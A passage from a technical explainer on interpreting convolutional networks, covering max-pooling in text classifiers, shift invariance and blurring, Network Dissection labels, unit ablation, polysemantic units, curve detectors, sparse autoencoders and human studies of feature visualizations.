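F_ij = u_i · f_j                       score of phrase i on filter j
p_j  = max(0, max over i of F_ij)      pooled value of filter j
S_k  = Σ_j W_kj · p_j                  score of class k
```

Here u_i holds the word vectors of phrase i, f_j holds the weights of filter j, and W_kj is the weight of filter j for class k.

Barring ties, each pooled value above zero is the score of exactly one phrase, so a network with ten filters bases its answer on at most ten phrases. A phrase that doesn't have the highest score on any filter adds nothing to any class score, and replacing it with another such phrase wouldn't change the output. This follows from the formula, so it holds for any trained weights.

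Max-pooling also discards how often a phrase occurs and where. A review that praises a camera five times in the same words gets the same pooled values as one that does so once. Moving a sentence from the beginning of a review to the end changes only the few phrases that cross the sentence's boundaries. The class weights apply only to a phrase's score, so two phrases with the same score on a filter are interchangeable.

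Max-pooling complicates the erasure tests described earlier. If the best phrase on a filter scores 6.4 and the second-best scores 6.0, deleting the best one lowers the pooled value by only 0.4, because the second-best phrase replaces it. So when a review contains two strong phrases of praise, deleting them one at a time can make it look as if neither mattered.

### Phrases that survive by accident

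Max-pooling keeps the highest score from every filter, whether or not the text contains anything relevant to that filter. The usual account is that each filter detects one family of closely related phrases and pooling selects the phrases relevant to the decision, but some of the selected phrases may be irrelevant. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a review that praises a product for fitting perfectly and offering good protection. On one of the six filters, out of ten, that count towards the negative class, the highest-scoring phrase was "good protection", with a score of 2.11, because the review contained no strong complaint that could have scored higher.

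They call such phrases accidental, and they call phrases that survive because of a high score deliberate. To separate the two, they set a threshold for each filter. They first assigned each filter to the class for which it has the largest weight. They then ran the network on many texts and recorded each filter's pooled value and whether the network's answer matched the filter's class. The threshold is the lowest pooled value above which the answer matched the class at least 75% of the time.

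In a test on the movie reviews, setting every pooled value below its filter's threshold to zero removed about 44% of the pooled values and raised accuracy slightly. One filter lost 99.99% of its values, so it had contributed almost nothing useful.

This is good evidence that many surviving phrases don't matter much, because it comes from an intervention on the network, not just a correlation. However, accuracy is an average over reviews, so the network may have changed its answer on some of them, with new correct answers offsetting new errors. The small values were also part of the original class scores, so listing only the deliberate phrases makes the explanation shorter and easier to read, but its contributions no longer add up exactly to the score. The 44% figure also depends on the network and on the 75% cut-off. Jacovi and colleagues note that with more filters, each one agrees less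 often with the final answer, so the same cut-off discards more.

*Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification* (2019) challenges the link between high scores and relevance more directly. It replaced the maximum with the second-highest value, then the third-highest, and so on, and performance rose and fell without a clear pattern. This is evidence against a general rule that the highest value is the most informative. It is weaker evidence about any one network trained with max-pooling, since training can fit the filters to whichever value the network keeps.

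### What one filter responds to

A phrase's score is a sum with one term for each word, because each word has its own share of the filter's weights. Jacovi and colleagues call these shares slots. Here are the scores of four phrases on one filter from the electronics network:

```
                           slot 1   slot 2   slot 3   score
still working perfect       1.58     1.22     3.62     6.42
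works as good               1.91     1.45     2.08     5.44
still holding strong        1.58     1.81     1.98     5.37
saves delight invaluable    2.52     2.29     4.19     9.00
```

"Still working perfect" was the highest-scoring phrase that occurred in real text. The last line combines the highest-scoring word for each slot, and that combination did not occur in the text. Averaged over the filters, the highest-scoring real phrase scored 30% below the highest-scoring possible phrase.

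This additive structure makes the network unusually easy to simulate. If a network has ten three-word filters, someone with a table of every word's score in every slot could work out its answer for a 50-word review with about 1,500 look-ups and some addition. That is tedious, but it meets Lipton's requirement of reasonable time, which ResNet doesn't.

The 30% gap shows why a list of a filter's highest-scoring words describes it poorly. In the filter above, "crt" (a type of screen) scores 2.10 in the first slot, more than "still" or "works". Jacovi and colleagues suggest that this score is essentially random. If "crt" hardly ever comes before high-scoring words in real reviews, its score rarely affects a maximum, so training doesn't correct it. An attacker could also exploit the gap by inserting a few odd phrases into a review to push pooled values beyond their normal range, a possibility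 they left for future work.

They found two further reasons for the gap. One is that a single filter can respond to several families of phrases, each relying on different slots. They grouped the phrases that passed a filter's threshold by their slot scores. On one Yelp filter, 83% fell into a group with phrases like "was super intriguing" and "also well worth", which score highest in the third slot. The other 17% included "go wrong when" and "go wrong pairing", which score highest in the first two. This second group also counts as praise, because Yelp reviewers mostly write "go wrong" after "can't" or "won't".

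The label "praise" would still mislead someone using it to predict the network. The filter covers three words, so "go wrong when" gets the same score in "you can't go wrong when" and in "things go wrong when". A reader who knew only the first group would not expect the filter to respond to the second phrase. Many units in image networks are polysemantic in a similar way.

The other reason is that some slots rule phrases out. In the electronics network, "is extremely useful" scores 2.30 + 3.24 + 3.96 = 9.50 on one filter. "Not" scores −3.40 in the second slot, so "is not useful" scores only 2.86. Jacovi and colleagues found such cases by searching for low-scoring phrases that differ from a high-scoring one by a single word. Other examples are "is only useful" (3.44) and "not very satisfied" (4.66, against 9.26 for "am very satisfied").

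A word that lowers a phrase's filter score can influence the output without appearing in any phrase that survives pooling. If a review contains "is not useful" and no other phrase that strongly activates the filter, the pooled value may come from an unrelated phrase. A list of surviving phrases would then omit "not", even though deleting that word could change the output considerably. To explain the output, we therefore need to know which phrases nearly survived and which words stopped them. Jacovi and colleagues propose marking these in the explanation alongside the deliberate phrases.

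It is also unclear how much the filters rely on phrases rather than single words. Marzban and Crick, in *Interpreting Convolutional Networks Trained on Textual Data*, trained a network with two convolutional layers on 50,000 movie reviews from IMDb. They froze the first layer's filters, shuffled the slots within each filter, and retrained the rest of the network. Accuracy fell only from 83.2% to 81.4%. Shuffling slots across all the filters lowered it to 78.5%, and using random first-layer weights lowered it to 67.9%. A network trained on only the 5% of words they rated most important reached 82.5%.

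These results suggest that much of the information is in single words and that their order adds little, but they don't transfer directly to Jacovi and colleagues' networks. Marzban and Crick pooled over pairs of neighbouring values instead of the whole text, and the retrained layers could partly compensate for the shuffling. Marzban and Crick also removed common function words beforehand, and standard lists of these include "not", whose position mattered most in the examples above.

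### Pooling as a theory of abstraction

In the text classifier, max-pooling takes the maximum over the whole text, so a phrase gets the same pooled value wherever it appears. Image networks usually pool over small patches and repeat this at several depths. The usual explanation is that each round adds a small tolerance to shifts in position, and these add up until the network can recognise a chair from many angles and in many places.

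In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), the philosopher Cameron Buckner built a theory of abstraction on this explanation. He starts with a problem in John Locke's claim that we form the general idea of a triangle from particular triangles. These have incompatible properties, since a triangle may or may not have a right angle or equal sides. Locke wrote that the general idea must be "all and none of these at once", and George Berkeley ridiculed him for it. Berkeley and David Hume proposed that we reason with particular triangles that stand for the rest. This requires choosing suitable examples, which Hume attributed to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

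Buckner argues that the mind transforms its representations step by step so that examples of one category end up close together. He borrows a comparison from neuroscience in which the categories are sheets of paper crumpled into one ball, and recognition means unfolding them until they can be separated. The crumpling comes mostly from "nuisance variation", such as differences in position, size and rotation.

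Buckner argues that convolutional networks do this unfolding by alternating two operations. Convolution detects a feature in particular places and poses, and max-pooling passes on the strongest response regardless of which place or pose produced it. Max-pooling thus performs the "leaving out" of irrelevant detail that the empiricists never explained. On this account, one representation is more abstract than another, for a given set of tasks, if it tolerates more of the variation that those tasks require it to ignore. His evidence includes networks that labelled chairs in cluttered photographs with 50–70% accuracy. According to the commentary *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), his later book defends the much broader claim that deep networks can explain a wide range of human and animal mental abilities.

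A standard max-pooling layer works on each feature map separately. It takes the maximum over neighbouring positions in one filter's output, not across filters for edges at different angles, so tolerance of rotation has to come from the learned weights that combine the maps.

Buckner acknowledges a dispute over whether networks need max-pooling in particular, and he claims only that some operation must gather responses as max-pooling does. He also reports a finding that the deepest layers contain the most accessible information about an object's position and pose, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pooling simply discards this information.

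### Networks without pooling learn the same tolerance

Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018), in *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, tested whether pooling is responsible for the networks' tolerance to deformation. To distort each ImageNet image, they laid a 5×5 grid of points over it, moved each point at random by up to 10 pixels in each direction, and smoothly stretched the image to fit. They then measured how much each layer's values differed between the original and the distorted image. To put these differences on a common scale, they divided them by the typical difference in the layer's values between two unrelated images.

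The CIFAR-10 experiments compared five ways to shrink a feature map: max-pooling, average pooling, keeping the top-left value of each 2×2 block, a stride-2 convolution with a rectifier, and the same convolution without one. Each version was trained five times from different random weights. The ImageNet experiments compared only max-pooling and the strided convolution with a rectifier.

Before training, the networks with pooling were clearly more stable under distortion than those without it. Training made them more sensitive, and by the end all the versions had nearly the same pattern of sensitivity from layer to layer. Ruderman and colleagues conclude that pooling initially makes a network too stable for the task, and that training has to undo some of that stability.

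They traced the final stability largely to smooth kernels, in which neighbouring weights are similar. When a pattern moves by a pixel under a smooth kernel, it meets nearly the same weights and gets nearly the same score. Smoothing the random initial kernels before training made a network more stable. On artificial tasks with stronger distortions within each class, training produced smoother kernels. When they replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, the five designs no longer reached similar stability, so that similarity depends on the task as well as the images.

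The results of Ruderman and colleagues are consistent with Buckner's broader claim, since the networks did become tolerant of distortion, but they contradict the narrower explanation that max-pooling accounts for this tolerance. The presence of pooling layers was a good predictor of a network's stability before training but a poor one afterwards. However, they measured average stability over random distortions, and a network that is stable on average can still change its output after a particular small shift.

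### A shift of one pixel

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often this happens. They showed 1,000 ImageNet photographs to six trained networks and tested four one-pixel changes to each photograph: moving an ordinary crop diagonally, moving a shrunken copy on a black background, moving a shrunken copy on a background filled in from the photograph's edges, and enlarging the shrunken copy. People can't see any of these changes.

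VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 changed their top answer for 5–14% of the images with ordinary crops and for 11–29% on the black background. In the versions from one software library, VGG16 changed its answer less often than ResNet50 (11% against 29%), as we might expect, because VGG16 has five max-pooling layers, while ResNet50 has one and otherwise shrinks its maps with strided convolutions. In the versions from another library, the two were almost equal (18% against 20%).

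Azulay and Weiss attribute the network's sensitivity to shifts to subsampling, which keeps only every second value of a map. Suppose a channel responds to a wheel only when the wheel is exactly at the centre of the receptive field. With a stride of 2, the channel responds to a wheel centred on an even pixel but gives zero for one centred on an odd pixel, so a zero in the map doesn't mean there is no wheel. InceptionResNetV2 shrinks the image by a factor of 60 in each direction, so only one shift in 3,600 is certain to leave its final values intact. Without subsampling, global average pooling would give the same output after every shift, apart from effects at the borders.

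Training on randomly placed crops could still make a network less sensitive to shifts. Azulay and Weiss found that this works mainly for images that resemble those in the training set. ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers, for instance, are mostly centred close-ups of the face. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the network's answer for images whose features closely matched those of their nearest training images, but did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical images.

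### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, showed that max-pooling consists of two operations and that only one of them causes the problem. The first takes the maximum at every position, and the second throws away every other result. His example is a row of eight values, treated as a loop so that nothing falls off the end:

```
input                      0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1
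maximum of each pair       0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1
keep 1st, 3rd, 5th, 7th    0   1   0   1
keep 2nd, 4th, 6th, 8th      1   1   1   1
```

Moving the input by one place switches between the last two lines. Their averages are 0.5 and 1, so even the output of global average pooling would change substantially when only the input's position had changed.

Zhang fixes this by blurring the second line before discarding values. Each value becomes a weighted average of itself (weight ½) and its two neighbours (¼ each), so the two results become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. They still differ, but their averages are now equal. The same blur works with strided convolutions.

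On ImageNet, Zhang measured consistency, which is how often a network gives the same answer for two random shifts of one image. The strongest blur he tried raised ResNet50's consistency from 89.2% to 91.3%, removing about a fifth of the disagreements. Its accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0%, although blurring discards information. AlexNet's consistency rose more, from 78.2% to 82.5%. For a VGG network trained on shifted CIFAR-10 images, the strongest blur raised consistency from 96.6% to 98.8% but lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 93.2%.

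In a later version of their paper, Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks and found that shifting a shrunken image by one pixel could still change the answer about 15% of the time. They explain why with an example roughly like this one. After blurring and subsampling, a single bright point may give 0, 4, 4, 0 in one position and 1, 6, 1, 0 when moved by a pixel, and both rows add up to 8. If the next layer subtracts 5 and applies a rectifier, the first row becomes all zeros while the second keeps a 1. Blurring therefore guarantees equal sums only until the next rectifier, after which the result depends on the learned weights.

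Later work had similar limits. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) introduced a pooling layer that provably preserves shifts, but the proof may not hold for networks with several such layers. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) found that blurring always helped on handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10 it made a network without subsampling much less tolerant of shifts.

Azulay and Weiss made a network fully tolerant of shifts by removing all subsampling. On CIFAR-10, it gave the same answer after every shift, including for shrunken images unlike any in its training set. Its accuracy was about 80%, the same as an ordinary version's. They thought the method needed too much computation for larger images.

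## Feature maps as detectors of visual concepts

The position of a high value in a feature map shows where a filter responded, but someone still has to work out what it responded to. With BagNet, people looked at the highest-scoring patches and saw fingers. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a procedure that automatically labels every channel of a network and scores how well each label fits. If the labels were reliable, anyone could read a layer as a list of the things in a photograph and where they are.

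### Labelling a channel

The procedure needs images that already have labels for what is where. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into one, called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. A dark pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". For each channel, or unit, the steps are:

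1. Run all the images through the network and find the value that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, counted over the whole collection.
2. Enlarge the unit's map for each image to the size of the labelled image, and mark the pixels above that value.
3. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are marked, labelled or both. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
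4. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU, and count it as a detector of that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

To score a whole layer, Bau and colleagues count the distinct concepts that have at least one detector, so ten airplane units count once.

Units are labeled without using the classes that the network learned to predict, and the labels often name concepts outside those classes. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "airfield" and "ski resort". The network was trained without object labels, yet units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, including airplanes.

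### How much overlap is 0.04?

Suppose a unit's marked region has 1,000 pixels and people have labelled 1,000 pixels as "lamp". If the two regions share 77 pixels, their union has 1,923, and the IoU is just above 0.04. That is enough for the unit to count as a lamp detector, although 92% of its marked pixels are not on a lamp and 92% of the lamp pixels are unmarked.

A much better detector can get almost the same score. If 500 marked pixels all lie on lamps, and lamps cover 12,000 pixels, the IoU is 500/12,000, or about 0.042. Such cases are likely because the procedure marks only 0.5% of the pixels. A concept that covers 5% of the pixels can't score much above 0.1, even if every marked pixel lies on it. Two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would have an IoU of about 0.0025, so 0.04 is lenient but well above chance.

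The philosopher Timo Freiesleben finds these scores unimpressive. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), he points out that even the best units shown reach an IoU of only about 30%, and that Bau and colleagues give no reason for setting the threshold at 0.04. Only a small fraction of the units pass, even in ResNet, which had the most detectors. Part of this is due to the 0.5% cut-off, but he is right that "detector" suggests more than the threshold requires.

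The airplane unit in VGG-16 had a low IoU but still gave a useful signal, because it was much better at indicating that an airplane was present than at outlining it. Its IoU was 9.0%, measured with a 1% cut-off and with software labelling the pixels. Bau, Zhu and colleagues then used only the unit's highest value in each ImageNet photograph to decide whether the photograph showed an airplane. The balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on airplanes and on other objects, was 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

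Bau and colleagues report that changing the IoU threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The activation cut-off matters more for interpreting a single unit. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, describes two units that respond most strongly to paintings and to horses. Lowering the cut-off to include more of the units' moderate values changed the best label for both to "brown". The next layer receives these moderate values as well as the top 0.5%, so on many images the "horse" unit may pass on little more than the presence of something brown.

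The labels are also limited to Broden's vocabulary. A unit that responded perfectly to the corners of rooms would not count as a detector, because Broden has no such concept. A unit that responded only to the legs of wooden stools might not count either, because those legs are a small part of everything labelled "chair".

### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues checked the labels with online workers, using an AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of scene. Workers wrote a short description of each unit after seeing patches from the images that activated it most, and other workers judged whether the description fit. In the fifth convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 units had a description that passed, and Bau and colleagues counted these as interpretable.

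Another group of raters judged 71% of the automatic labels for these 194 units to be descriptive, compared with 91% of the descriptions written by people. A little over half of all the units in the layer had both an agreed meaning and a descriptive automatic label. In the first layer, only 37% of the automatic labels for interpretable units were descriptive. In the fifth layer, 75% of the labels for object units were descriptive, but only 39% of those for texture units were.

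The disagreements matter to anyone using the labels. The procedure labelled one unit "crosswalk", while people had described it as responding to horizontal lines. Anyone relying on the label "crosswalk" wouldn't expect the unit to respond to a window blind.

The workers saw only the 15 images with the strongest responses, so the 71% doesn't measure how well the labels fit images with weaker responses. It also doesn't measure whether a person could use a label to predict a unit's response to a new image.

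### Mixing the channels

We would learn little from labeling a channel if random mixtures of channels looked just as meaningful. Szegedy and colleagues claimed in 2013 that they do, and Bau and colleagues tested this claim on the same fifth layer of AlexNet.

The layer's 256 channels give a vector of 256 numbers at each position in the image. Bau and colleagues multiplied every vector by the same random rotation matrix, which turns it into 256 mixtures of the original values without losing any information. This is the same kind of mixing as the earlier replacement of two maps with their sum and difference, but with 256 channels.

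The rotation reduced the number of distinct detectors in the layer by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. Zhou, Bau and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of detectors fell in both.

The rotated layer can nevertheless support exactly the same predictions. If f(x) is the layer's output for image x, g is the rest of the network, and Q is the rotation, then

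```
r = Q f(x)                      rotated layer
g(Qᵀ r) = g(Qᵀ Q f(x)) = g(f(x))
```

The matrix Qᵀ reverses the rotation. Zhou, Bau and colleagues also checked that AlexNet's dense layers can be trained on rotated inputs. Retrained from scratch, these layers reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

These results support interpreting channels individually, because the labels fit single trained channels much better than they fit random mixtures of those channels. They also show that a network's accuracy is not evidence that its channels are interpretable, since two networks can give the same output for every image while one has a fifth as many detectors as the other.

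Random mixtures still produced some detectors, so an IoU above 0.04 is not enough to show that a channel has a special meaning. The experiment also tested only random mixtures, and some carefully chosen ones might be easier to interpret than the channels.

The reason for the channels' advantage is less clear. The rectifiers after AlexNet's convolutions may favour individual channels, as explained earlier, but the experiment didn't test this. Details of training affect the number of detectors. Batch normalization, which rescales each channel's values during training, considerably reduced the number in AlexNet, though it raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets training rotate the channels more easily.

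### Does the network use its detectors?

Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. Network Dissection tests only the first condition. If all the weights leading out of the airplane unit were zero, the unit would keep its label and its IoU but have no effect on any output.

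In the last layer before a linear classifier, each unit's effect on a class score is easy to calculate because the score is a sum of the units' contributions, as in a class activation map. Zhou, Bau and colleagues used these contributions to explain how a classifier built on ResNet's features recognised human activities. For one photograph labelled "fishing", the units with large contributions had the labels "person", "tree", "river" and "water". The classifier misclassified a photograph of gardening as "cutting vegetables", and one of the leading units had detected the ground as a table. The contributions are exact, but the explanation can be wrong if the units' labels are inaccurate, and listing only a few leading units omits many smaller contributions.

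AlexNet's fifth layer has several dense layers after it, so there is no such sum. Researchers have to remove units and see what changes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this by setting a unit's whole map to zero. They compared the damage with the unit's class selectivity, defined as

```
selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)
```

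where m is its mean activity for the class that activates it most and r is its mean activity for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for ships and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

Morcos and colleagues found that highly selective units were no more important than others. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, removing more selective units did less damage (the correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.428), mostly because of the early layers. In later layers there was no relationship. They concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading. They noted that they had measured selectivity for classes such as "ship" but not for features such as wheels, so their results don't directly test the labels from Network Dissection.

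They measured the damage to performance over all classes together, which can hide a large effect on one class. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 percentage points and on "bedroom" by 15. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the overall figure by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points.

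Removing a single unit from the fifth layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points for over half of the units. This is limited evidence of specialisation, because the largest of 365 losses will be well above the typical one, and a 10-point loss is only 20 of a class's 200 test images. A comparison with random directions is better evidence. Zhou, Sun and colleagues rotated the layer's activations, removed one of the resulting mixtures of units and reversed the rotation. The greatest loss for any class was generally smaller than when they removed a real unit. The units are therefore more specialised than random mixtures in what they affect as well as in what they respond to.

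They also tested how well a unit's responses predict its role. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from each unit's overlap with Broden's concepts, which scene's recognition would worsen most if the unit were removed. On two networks it had not seen, the classifier was right for 38.7% of the units, which is far better than guessing among 365 scenes but still less than half.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues removed several units at once from the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16. They ranked the layer's 512 units by how much the removal of each one lowered the network's accuracy on a class, using training images, and then measured the effect on other images. For "ski resort", they tested how well the network could separate ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50%:

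| Units removed | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| all but the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held for the other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by an average of only 3.6%. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also reported that some units mattered for most classes, some for a few, and some for none.

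Freiesleben considers the evidence from ablation weak. He puts the average loss for a class in the experiments of Zhou, Sun and colleagues at about 8%, and he expects that removing all 37 of ResNet's airplane units would make it only slightly worse at detecting airplanes. The ski resort result suggests that removing a group of units can do far more damage than one would expect from removing them singly. However, it comes from another network, and Bau, Zhu and colleagues chose the units by their effect on the class, not by their labels. The four most important units for ski resorts did respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, as one would expect. A stricter test would be to choose all the snow units in advance, predict which scenes the network will classify less accurately without them, and check that its accuracy on other scenes doesn't fall.

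Bau, Zhu and colleagues came closer to such a test with a convolutional network that generates pictures of churches. Removing 20 tree units eliminated more than half of the tree area and left other objects intact, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that trees had covered. Activating 20 door units could turn a window into a door, but it didn't add doors to trees or the sky. These interventions confirm the labels well, but only for a generator, where the units help to produce objects instead of detecting them. The door result also shows that a unit's effect depends on the rest of the network's activity at that location.

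The size of the damage also depends on how researchers remove a unit. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average values was more harmful than setting them to zero, so there is no single measure of a unit's importance. A small effect may also mean that other units can do the same job.

### Units that respond to several things

Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, by working out what its units respond to and how they connect. In *Zoom In* (2020), they argued that this could uncover meaningful algorithms in the weights. But they also found polysemantic units, which respond to more than one concept and so don't have one label to test. Images generated to activate one such unit as strongly as possible contained what look like cat heads, car fronts and the bodies of bees.

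Network Dissection gives each unit only its best label, even if the unit responds to several concepts. If a unit that responded to both cats and cars were labelled "cat", someone using the label to explain why the network recognised a car would wrongly conclude that the network had detected a cat. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found milder cases in GoogLeNet, including a unit that responded to both horses and dogs and another that responded to white ellipsoids and jets. "Four-legged animal" might cover horses and dogs, but a common label for white ellipsoids and jets is harder to find.

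Freiesleben doubts that generated images can establish even a list of meanings. The images change with the random starting image and the exact objective, and they are ambiguous enough that people can easily see familiar things in them. This is a good reason to also check real images that produce weak and moderate responses.

A common explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by using combinations of units. Here is a made-up example with three features and two units:

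```
            unit 1    unit 2
wheel         1         0
fur           0         1
window        0.7       0.7
```

Unit 1 responds to wheels and windows, and unit 2 to fur and windows, so neither has a single meaning. The next layer can still detect a window when both units are active. This fails when a wheel and fur occur at the same position, because both units then have the value 1, which matches the pattern for a strong window. The arrangement works well if that rarely happens. The meaning is then in the pattern across units, so labeling each unit separately will miss it.

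### Curve detectors

The best evidence that single units can be meaningful comes from a family of units in InceptionV1 that respond to curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Nick Cammarata and colleagues claimed that each unit responds to curves in a particular orientation and that the family covers all orientations. They tested this with artificial images of curves, varying the radius and the angle. They also sorted natural images by how strongly each unit responded, so that they didn't rely only on the strongest examples. Edges and angles produced weak responses, which they considered a natural by-product of detecting curves. They found no sign that the units also respond to something unrelated, and concluded that any such responses would have to be rare.

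*Curve Circuits* (2021) explains how curve units compute their responses. It works out an algorithm from the trained weights, then uses the algorithm's main ideas to set the weights of a new network by hand. The handmade units responded much like the trained ones to curves across a range of radii and orientations.

This algorithm is plausible because an arc consists of short edges whose angles change steadily along its length. A filter could detect an arc by adding evidence for the expected angle at each position and subtracting evidence for conflicting angles.

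This is stronger evidence than a label with a high IoU. The description predicts how a unit's response will change when the curve turns or its radius changes, and researchers can check this on images they construct. Rebuilding the units also tests whether the description is detailed enough to reproduce what they do. However, the match was approximate, and curves are an unusually favourable case because they have an exact geometric definition, unlike a concept such as "dog". The curve units are also in an early part of the network, so understanding them explains one feature that contributes to an output such as "teapot", but not how later layers combine it with other features.

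### Splitting units with sparse autoencoders

Later work on the same network suggests that even this family was incomplete when described in terms of units. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to five of its early layers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's values as a sum of a few patterns chosen from a larger set:

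```
x ≈ b + f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + ...
```

Here x is the vector of channel values at one position, b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed pattern across the channels, and each f measures how strongly the corresponding pattern is present. Training penalises both errors in the sum and large values of f, and the second penalty pushes most of those values to zero. In two of the layers, Gorton used eight times as many patterns, or features, as channels. If the superposition hypothesis is correct, these features should be easier to interpret than the channels.

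Gorton found features that closely matched the known curve detectors, and others that responded to curves at orientations in between, to which no single unit responded strongly. These gaps conflict with the earlier claim that the units cover all orientations. One unit that earlier researchers could not categorise split into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts and more complex patterns.

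Another unit responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into one feature for each orientation and a third feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. In these, the double-curve feature was weaker and the two single-curve features were stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also means the features found depend partly on how strong a penalty the researcher chooses.

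Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents examples without a systematic comparison. Gorton judged the features by looking at natural images across ten levels of activation, at generated images and, for curves, at artificial images. This is more careful than looking only at the strongest responses, but it addresses only Freiesleben's condition about when a part is active. Showing that the network relies on these features would require changing them and measuring the effect on its output.

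InceptionV1 divides its later layers into parallel branches with kernels of different sizes. When Gorton trained an autoencoder on a whole layer, many features were spread across these branches. Gorton had trained the first autoencoders on single branches, assuming that each feature would stay in the branch whose kernel suited it best. Curve features were among the most concentrated, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continued this work and reported examples of superposition across layers as well. It lists automated interpretation of the features as a next step towards understanding the whole network.

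A sparse autoencoder rewrites the values at each position in a layer separately, so each of its features still has a map showing where it is active. These features replace the network's own channels as the parts to interpret. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), a framework for testing the labels given to units, counts channels, mixtures of channels and autoencoder features all as units and applies the same tests to each. Autoencoder features may have clearer meanings than channels, but they come from a second trained network, their sum only approximates the original values, and there can be eight times as many of them as channels.

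## Whether people can use feature maps to predict a network

When raters checked Network Dissection's labels, they judged whether a description fit images they could already see. Predicting a network's behavior on new images is a harder test. Someone who understands a unit should be able to predict whether it will respond strongly to a new photograph, and if they understand the whole classifier, they should be able to predict which class it will choose, including when it will be wrong. People who can predict a unit's response may still be unable to predict the class, because the output depends on hundreds of units and on the weights that combine them.

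### Choosing the image that activates a unit

A popular way to show what a unit responds to is to generate an image that activates it as strongly as possible, which researchers call a feature visualization. The procedure starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels:

```
x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x
```

Here x is the image, a(x) is the unit's activity, usually averaged over its feature map, and η sets the size of each step. The network's weights stay fixed while the pixels change. Following the gradient alone tends to produce noise that people can't interpret, so researchers add penalties for unnatural images and shift or rotate the image slightly between steps. The generated cat heads and car fronts described earlier came from this kind of procedure.

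Because these additions are meant to make the images look better, the images may no longer describe the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on ten people in a laboratory in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated one feature map of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it very weakly. The participant then chose which of two new photographs would activate the map strongly. Without reference images, people did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

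In Borowski and colleagues' experiment, participants were right 82% of the time with feature visualizations as references and 92% of the time with ordinary ImageNet photographs. They were also faster and more confident with the photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline.

A second experiment with 23 people found a wider gap, 72% against 91%. Participants who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. Feature maps that researchers had selected as especially readable gave no significant advantage over randomly chosen ones. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to about 65% for a visualization and 73% for a photograph. An article that illustrates a unit with a single picture therefore gives readers much less information for predicting what the unit responds to.

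Testing with photographs may favour photographs as references, but this seems justified because, as Borowski and colleagues argue, the purpose is to explain how units behave on natural images. A more serious limitation is that the two test photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activity. If the references are full of dogs and only one test photograph shows a dog, a participant can choose correctly without knowing whether the unit responds to ears, fur or whole dogs.

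### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

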